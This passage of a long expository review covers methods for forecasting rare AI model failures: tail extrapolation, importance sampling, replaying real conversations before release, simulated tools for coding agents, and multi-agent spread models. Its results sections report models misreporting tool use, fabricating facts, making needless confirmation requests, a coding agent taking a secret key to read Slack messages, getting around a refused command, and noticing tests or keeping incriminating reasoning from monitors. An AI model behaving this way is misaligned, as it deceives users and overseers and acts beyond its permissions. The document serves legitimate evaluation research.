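The chance of at least one failure can be high even if every query is fairly safe, because many small probabilities add up. If the line in the invented case held throughout, a million queries would produce at least one failure about 74% of the time, even though the riskiest query would typically have only a 6.5% chance of failure.

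### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The team split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger deployment sets, then made forecasts from the evaluation sets and checked them against the deployment sets. For forecasts about the worst query, the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

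They compared the line with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
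| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was better on all three, but its average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. It came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude to produce that average. The large misses mostly concerned very small probabilities. Larger evaluation sets helped the line much more than the bell curve, whose shape depends mainly on ordinary queries. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the line was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

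The direction of the error matters as well, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. In the table, a forecast ten times too high counts as being as bad as one ten times too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets the evaluator penalise one error more than the other.

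In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the worst query after release would be no worse than the worst in the test.

They also tried a case without hostile users. They gave a model about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a health or legal assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power or help it avoid being switched off. The line's average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When they combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

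### How far the line can reach

None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude. For aggregate risk, the team extrapolated from 1,000 queries to 500,000, but they had to reuse queries to do so. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range they tested, though they suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation.

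Small errors at the start of the line grow as the line is extended. In the invented case, if the evaluator had found half or double the original probability for the top-0.1% query, the forecast for a million queries would have been about 3% or 14% instead of 6.5%. A line through ten noisy points can easily be off by that much.

The test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments also leave out people who rewrite their queries after a refusal. Those people are the most likely to find a query that works.

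Even if the test and deployment queries come from the same source, the test may miss an important kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a rare kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries will contain none of these about 90% of the time. A million queries will contain about 100, which will cause about 50 failures. The line in the invented case implies only one or two failures, because it correctly describes the ordinary queries but doesn't account for the rare ones. A climate modeller who had studied only unbroken stratocumulus would have the same problem at 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide, when the clouds could break up.

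Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguish this error from two others. The first is noise in the ten highest scores. The usual way of plotting them treats the top scores as slightly more common than they are on average, which makes the line rise too fast and helps explain the cautious bias. The second is curvature. If the true tail bends, a straight line will be too high or too low, depending on the direction.

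Jones and colleagues then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They had generated their earlier queries on each topic from much the same instructions, so those samples may have contained fewer unusual kinds of query than the real prompts did.

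A larger sample didn't reliably solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar measure for one of the models at ten times the sample size. The forecasts were too low on average from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. This suggests the tail was not straight over that range, so an evaluator who had checked the line at one scale could still get the forecast wrong at the next.

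The proposed remedy is to train the model itself until the line fits. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. A gentler version, which barely changed the model, cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But in early runs on such prompts, the forecasts improved while the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. In climate terms, the method is like changing the atmosphere to suit the parametrization. A developer can change a model this way, but must then check that the system still works and that failures have not moved somewhere the score doesn't measure.

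### Floods and heatwaves

Engineers and climate scientists have used extreme-value theory for much longer. An engineer may need to know the height of a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year, but have only 50 years of river records. The engineer fits a curve to the largest floods and extends it. This works if future floods come from the same processes as past ones. The old records are a poor guide if towns have paved over the land upstream, or if the first hurricane on record hits a river that usually floods from melting snow.

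The heatwave of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest of North America, which killed hundreds of people, showed the weakness of such estimates. Fischer (2023) reports in *The record-shattering 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* that standard methods that assume an unchanging climate, applied to records up to the year before, implied the event would never happen. Allowing for global warming still gave a probability of zero or nearly zero.

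The fitted curve may have a highest possible value, in which case it gives anything above that value a probability of zero. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) reports that heatwaves in Russia, France and British Columbia all exceeded upper limits calculated from earlier data. The Gumbel line has no such limit on the score, so an evaluator who uses it will never declare a failure impossible, though the forecast probability can still be far too low.

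The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated probability. In Portland, Oregon, the temperature reached 116°F (47 °C), about 5 °C above the previous record. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a curve with a slowly falling tail to Portland's temperatures and finds that such heat should return every 300 to 1,000 years. Part of the disagreement may come from the data, since Fischer notes that the estimate also depends on whether the fit includes the event itself.

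More data of the right kind can also help. *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* finds that no one could have predicted the event from a single weather station's records, even after allowing for climate change, and gets more accurate probabilities by analysing all the region's stations together. It is easier for an evaluator to fit all three types of tail to the same scores and report how much the forecasts differ. Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well each type fits, but didn't do so in their experiments.

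### Making rare failures common enough to count

The tail fit needs an accurate estimate of each query's elicitation probability, and the single-sentence shortcut gives only a rough one. In 2026, several groups published better ways to measure these probabilities. Most of these methods use *importance sampling*, in which the evaluator studies an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration.

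Suppose the real model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer, and the altered model has a 1 in 10 chance. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each should count as a thousandth of a failure, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

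Angell and colleagues add a pattern to the model's internal activity that makes refusals less likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the risk enormously. For one model, it raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, a difference that a test with one wording per request would miss.

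They then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk for the other 70%, and their forecast was close to the true figure. This was easier than the forecasting Jones and colleagues did, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same original requests.

Rarer events need a better altered model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train one. They checked their estimates against independently calculated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The checks used small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The main danger is that the altered model may fail in only some of the ways the real one can, which would usually make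 the estimate too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the real model, repeatedly shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

A developer who has kept the version of a model from before its safety training can also extrapolate from what happens when that training is reversed. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse the changes that the training made to the model's word probabilities, and keep going past the earlier version until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there, work out how quickly it falls as the training is restored, and extend that trend to the safety-trained model.

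Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a model that occasionally writes insecure code for comparing passwords. Two thousand direct attempts typically produced no failures, while 1,024 attempts with an amplified version produced 124. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method again depends on a roughly straight trend, which they observed in their data but cannot derive. Pernice and Aranguri use a similar approach in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

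These methods need access to a model's internal workings or its word probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It finds the prompts that produce, for example, the longest tenth of answers, then searches similar prompts for the longest tenth of their answers, and so on. Three such steps reach a one-in-a-thousand event. With as few as 200 answers, the method could estimate how often a model would produce runaway text, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

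However, they generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure based on another model's vocabulary, and changing that procedure substantially changed the estimates. They therefore offer the figures as a standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

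## Replaying real conversations before release

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues need test queries from the same source as the real ones, but evaluators seldom have them. Williams and colleagues instead take conversations that people had with an earlier model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often its replies are bad. They call this *deployment simulation*.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

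Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a household budget, received a table, and then asked what the savings would be worth in ten years. The evaluator draws this second question at random from the messages users sent and deletes everything after it. GPT-5.4, which is not yet public, then receives the user's real messages and GPT-5.2's table, and writes only the reply to the second question.

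Another language model grades that reply, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 50 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The evaluator doesn't need to know how common each kind of conversation is, because a random sample already contains them in the right proportions.

An automated audit also searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, and the team adds any that turn up to the list. The team then freezes the list, the graders and the forecasts. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the measured rates with the forecasts. A grader that always misses half the cases would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, so the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high.

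The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all using the versions that reason before answering. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and left out business customers, temporary chats and anything with an attached file. The forecasts apply to these kinds of conversations, and people may well behave differently in the chats they choose not to share.

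Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven concern forbidden content, such as hateful text or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the result of a search. For these, the grader also reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before the reply.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These were their main forecasts, made after the model was in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

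### How close the forecasts came

The simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's existing set of *challenging prompts*, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Developers might expect a model that does worse on these prompts to do worse after release too. The prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The direction predicted by the simulation was right in 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

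For help with violent wrongdoing, unsafe answers to the challenging prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. The simulated rate also fell, from 26.2 to 15.9. Because the team simulated both models, any constant error in the simulation cancelled out in the comparison, as it does when a climate modeller subtracts today's simulated climate from a future one.

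The gap between 92% and 54% somewhat overstates the difference between the two methods. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the challenging prompts on that topic, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. Counting these three ties as half right would raise 54% to 65%. Thirteen cases is also a small sample for comparing two methods.

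The size of each rate is harder to forecast than its direction. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
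| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

That correlation is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that identifies the common ones will get a high figure. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

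### The forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Weather forecasters call this a persistence forecast, and it can be hard to beat over short periods. The simulation did better than the persistence forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed.

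The scoring rule measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, which gives common misbehaviours most of the weight. The simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools but lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where a model states something that its own reasoning treats as untrue. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. The registered analysis put it ahead because someone had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look much worse than it was. Because the result depends so much on one category, it is weak evidence for either method.

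The team points out that the simulation was more accurate than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly due to how the categories were grouped. The error of a no-change forecast is the change itself, so picking the categories that changed most also picks the ones where that forecast did worst. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The better argument for simulation is that it can predict a change, which a no-change forecast never can. Lying about tools roughly tripled, and a developer who had seen the simulated rate would have known to expect it.

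### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do a sum and then behaves as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. It implied 17 cases in a million replies when there were about 350, so a developer who trusted it would have thought the problem nearly solved. Chance can't explain the gap, because the GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean three or four cases in that sample, and the actual rate of 35.2 means about 70.

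The audit's one success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later audited a simulated release of that model, they found the behaviour. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT across the four releases. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer ones.

### Separating the two sources of error

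A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for example in how tools respond, or because people's conversations change between the old model and the new one. To separate these causes, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, on real conversations people had with it. If the replayed rate still differed from the real one, the simulated environment caused the difference. The difference between the rates in this replay and the original, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, came from the change in conversations.

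Suppose the true rate of a misbehaviour is 30 per 100,000. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives 10, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 12. The replay environment lowers the estimate by a factor of three, and using the old conversations raises it by a factor of 1.2, so the forecast is 2.5 times too low. The two errors partly cancel, as in a tuned climate model, and a forecast can be accurate even when both errors are large if they offset each other.

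For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. Such faults are easier to fix than errors caused by a change in what people ask.

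Replaying more recent conversations might reduce the other error. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the team began measuring GPT-5.4. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation.

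By July 2026, OpenAI was including these forecasts in its regular safety reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, will produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 on average, but 40% more forbidden sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When the team replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. Because the model and the conversations matched, that error reflects only the difference between the replay environment and real use.

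According to the same report, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. It could probably have done so by measuring GPT-5.5 again with the old graders. If developers improve a simulation without such a check, they have no record of how accurate the earlier forecasts were.

### Fixed seas and fixed conversations

Climate modellers use a similar shortcut. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), each centre runs its atmosphere model over recent decades with observed sea temperatures and sea ice instead of a simulated ocean. This prevents errors in an ocean model from distorting the simulated clouds and lets modellers compare atmosphere models under the same sea conditions. Replaying conversations similarly lets developers compare two language models on the same messages.

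Both methods leave out feedback. In an AMIP run, the sea keeps its observed temperature however much sunlight the clouds let through. If a model's clouds reflect 1 watt per square metre too much, the energy flows will be wrong but the temperatures will stay close to the observed ones. If the same atmosphere is joined to a simulated ocean, the simulated planet cools.

In a replay, the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. Suppose a new model encourages unhealthy dependence in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and each such reply leads to an average of 0.5 more because the user returns to the subject. This gain of 0.5 brings the total to 20. If the old model never behaved this way, its conversations contain no earlier bad replies to prompt more, so a replay finds only 10.

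Replaying the new model on its own conversations would find all 20, because those conversations already include its earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. This later check is the closest equivalent to an AMIP run, which uses sea temperatures from the period it simulates. A forecast made before release is more like simulating the atmosphere of 2050 with today's sea temperatures.

The check therefore puts a rough upper limit on the effect of the feedback that the forecast left out. For GPT-5.4, all the changes in the conversations, including feedback, altered the rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Feedback could plausibly affect encouragement of emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast (32.1 against 10.6 per 100,000), but part of that error must have come from the environment because it exceeds the limit. In preliminary experiments, simulating several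 turns of conversation instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

These results cover the second and third weeks after the release of a model much like its predecessor. They don't show what happens as people gradually give the model different kinds of work, or after a much larger jump in ability.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting services on other computers. By the time of the replay, those files and services have changed, and an evaluator can rarely rebuild them exactly. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

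Williams and colleagues have another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks to read a file, the simulator writes what the file would probably have contained. On its own, it does this badly, so the team gave it several aids:

- the original conversation, including the results that the real tools returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
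- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. To measure realism, they showed a language model two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation used no aids, the model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulation used all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

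The rate of misbehaviour matters more than whether the simulated endings look real, because realistic endings can still contain too much or too little of it. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitor to look for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's flagged tasks, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

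The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, but some of it may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Astra also behaved better in tests that scored its actions. In one test, Sol tried to get around a refused command in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

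### Signs that the model has noticed

Real conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished conversation came from real use or from an evaluation. They also searched the chains of thought for statements that the model was being tested for good behaviour, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

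| | Real use | Replays | Usual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested for good behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, none in ability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The model could recognize the usual tests by features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

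Models suspected a test slightly less often in the replays than in real use. A reply to the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises raise this suspicion, which would explain the difference when a replay has no simulated tools and so has fewer surprises.

This comparison was also easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations containing another model's replies, and it might detect the difference in style.

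The coding results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so 0.76% isn't a clean baseline for Astra. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism test, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated work for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter doesn't remove tasks where a model suspected a test and left it out of its reasoning.

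### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators can't repeat any of this directly because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free use of ChatGPT, with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in return for permission to publish their anonymised chats.

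Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In about 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result is better than one might expect from such old and simple conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking in the replays at a rate similar to that in real use, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not shown it in the original chats. An old conversation can reveal a new fault if an ordinary request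 triggers it.

The method worked much less well for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, such as false claims to have finished a job. Outside evaluators also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can often recognise an invented search result from the reply and the tool records, but it can hardly detect concealed doubt without the reasoning.

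WildChat also lets researchers compare models from companies that would never share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to expose serious misbehaviour, for the 11 models included in both. They are unsure why. Both methods may detect the same underlying safety, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced a similar ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

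### Failures too rare to replay

Replaying conversations can reveal only failures that occur in the sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million replays, and developers would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Forecasts of rates slightly above this limit are also unreliable. The forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 4.6 per 100,000. The forecast rate amounts to two or three cases in a sample of 200,000.

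Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for their overrepresentation. Evaluators could also combine replays with the methods for extrapolating to rare failures.

Neither approach helps if the old conversations contain nothing that would trigger the failure. When a new model can work unattended for a day, or use a tool that no earlier model had, nobody in the sample has asked for that. An evaluator then has to invent the tasks, and loses the main advantage of using real conversations.

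## Predicting many interacting agents from tests of one

A replayed conversation involves one model and one fixed set of messages. Many AI agents now read other agents' posts, copy their code and add to shared files, so each agent's output becomes part of the others' input. An evaluator who has tested one agent thoroughly still has to predict what a thousand of them will do together.

### Good scores and crashed simulations

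Climate modellers have a similar problem with the neural networks that some of them use in place of cloud formulas. A network that scores well offline can still fail in a coupled run, where its errors affect its later inputs. If it heats a layer of air slightly too much, its next input is a slightly warmer layer, and with a step every half hour it can add to the error 17,520 times a year. The air can drift into states absent from the training data, and the simulation may then become unstable enough to crash.

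Most studies had compared only a few coupled runs, so nobody knew how far offline scores predict coupled behaviour. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Hybrid Climate Simulation at Scale to Reliably Improve Machine Learning Parameterization*, trained 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine designs, and tried to run every one for a simulated year on an ocean-covered planet. These are five of the designs:

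| Design | Offline heating error (K per day) | Runs that finished | Median temperature error of finished runs (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.5 |
| Trained to reduce absolute instead of squared errors | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.6 |
| Trained without dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.5 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.2 |
| No data from the previous step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.3 |

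Dropout means switching off random parts of a network during training, usually to stop it memorising the data. Removing it improved the offline score and the climate of the coupled runs that finished, but more runs crashed. Training on absolute errors also improved the offline score, but in coupled runs it reduced crashes and worsened the climate of the runs that finished. Training on three climates made no detectable difference offline, but it reduced crashes and improved the climate in coupled runs. Some of the differences in the last column may come from selection, because temperature error is reported only for runs that finish, and a design with fewer crashes may include some inaccurate runs that would otherwise have crashed.

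Offline scores were still useful for comparing networks of the same design. Within the standard design, the rankings by offline and coupled error were close, with a correlation of 0.86. But the network with the smallest average temperature biases of all 2,970 came from a design in which five out of six runs crashed. A modeller who had tried one network of each design could easily have chosen the wrong design. The team estimates that it takes about 30 runs per design to detect the largest differences between designs and more than 300 to detect the smaller ones.

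In a 2024 competition, about 700 teams tried to imitate small cloud models and were scored only offline. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then ran networks based on the five winning entries in a climate model. Several quite different designs ran stably, which had long been difficult. Extra inputs, such as latitude and recent convection, improved every design's offline score. In the climate model, however, they reduced one design's drift and made another completely unstable.

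Modellers can repair a formula by repeatedly testing and changing it in the coupled model. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, started with a network that had predicted cloud processes well offline. To keep it running for ten simulated years, they had to prevent it from producing negative amounts of water, add examples of extreme changes to its training data, and retest it in the coupled model after each round of changes. With the revised network, the model reproduced the observed climate about as well as it did with the conventional formula.

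### Measuring one agent's response

The contrast between seeing 2 of 10 contacts share a post and seeing 20 of 100 comes from an experiment by Baumann and Starnini, who tried to use measurements of one agent to predict the behaviour of a population of 1,000. They told a small language model, Mistral 7B, that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They then showed it a post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked it to answer yes or no to sharing it.

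A *response function* gives the measured probability that a single agent takes a given action, depending on what it is shown. Here it is f(m, k), the probability that the agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini queried the agent 200 times for each combination of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155. This took about two million queries for each of four posts (two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun ownership).

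For every post, an agent was far more likely to share when 20 of its 100 contacts had shared than when 2 of its 10 had, even though the fraction was the same. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed only about 10%.

The choice of post affected sharing most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, agents shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

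### From one agent to a thousand

In the full simulations, each agent occupies a place in a network and can see only its own contacts. A few agents share the post at the start. The others decide again each time more of their contacts share it, and nobody can take a share back. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has therefore had m chances to say yes, and the probability that it has shared is

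F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k))…(1 − f(m, k))

If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing when one of its contacts has shared, a 20% chance when two have and a 40% chance when three have, then an agent that reaches three sharing contacts has a 57% chance of having shared.

*Mean-field theory* replaces each agent's particular contacts with average ones, so the network's behaviour can be calculated. The only unknown is q, the probability that a contact shares.

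Suppose everyone has five contacts and shares as soon as at least two of them have. The calculation follows influence outward through the network, so for each contact it counts only that contact's four other links. The chance that at least two of those four lead to sharers is

A(q) = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³

If a fraction s of the agents share from the start, q has to satisfy

q = s + (1 − s)A(q)

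We can solve this by putting q = s into the right-hand side, then repeatedly putting the result back in. With 5% of agents sharing at the start, q rises to 6.3%, then 7.1%, and settles just under 10%, and about 12% of agents end up sharing. With 6% at the start, q keeps rising until everyone shares. The tipping point is a starting share of 5.1%, so at 5% a small error in the response function can change the forecast from 12% to 100%.

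Baumann and Starnini use the measured F instead of the rule of two, and average over agents with different numbers of contacts, giving well-connected agents more weight because more links lead to them. They assume that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other, which was nearly true of the networks in the study.

The forecasts closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points, although the police post spread slightly more easily than predicted. Baumann and Starnini say they expected this agreement. The agents saw only the post, m and k, and remembered nothing, so the measured function described them almost completely. The forecast fails badly when it leaves out the number of contacts, which is a more informative result than the agreement.

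### The wrong tipping point

Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses into a single curve that depends only on the fraction of an agent's contacts sharing the post. They tested it on a network where most agents have three to five contacts and a few have more than a hundred. The measured response function predicted that a post would take off once between 4% and 13% of agents shared it at the start. The averaged curve predicted that it would take off even if almost no agents did. Across the starting fractions they tested, the averaged curve's forecasts of the final share of agents sharing the post were wrong by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post.

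The averaged curve is wrong because it gives each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents have it. Agents with ten or more contacts are 11% of the total but account for 94% of the average, and they need the smallest fraction to persuade them. Weighting the average by the number of agents reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Applying a response measured in one large group to everyone generally did even worse.

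The error can also go the other way. On a sparse network where agents average two contacts, the averaged curve gave a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when a third of an agent's contacts had shared it, but the measured chance for an agent with one sharing contact out of three was 82%. The averaged curve missed a cascade in which the post spread from 1.6% of agents to 73%. Since the direction of the error depends on the post, an evaluator can't correct it with a standard factor. The error disappears if every agent has the same number of contacts. It is largest near a tipping point, where each extra sharer leads to nearly one more, as in a climate with a gain close to 1.

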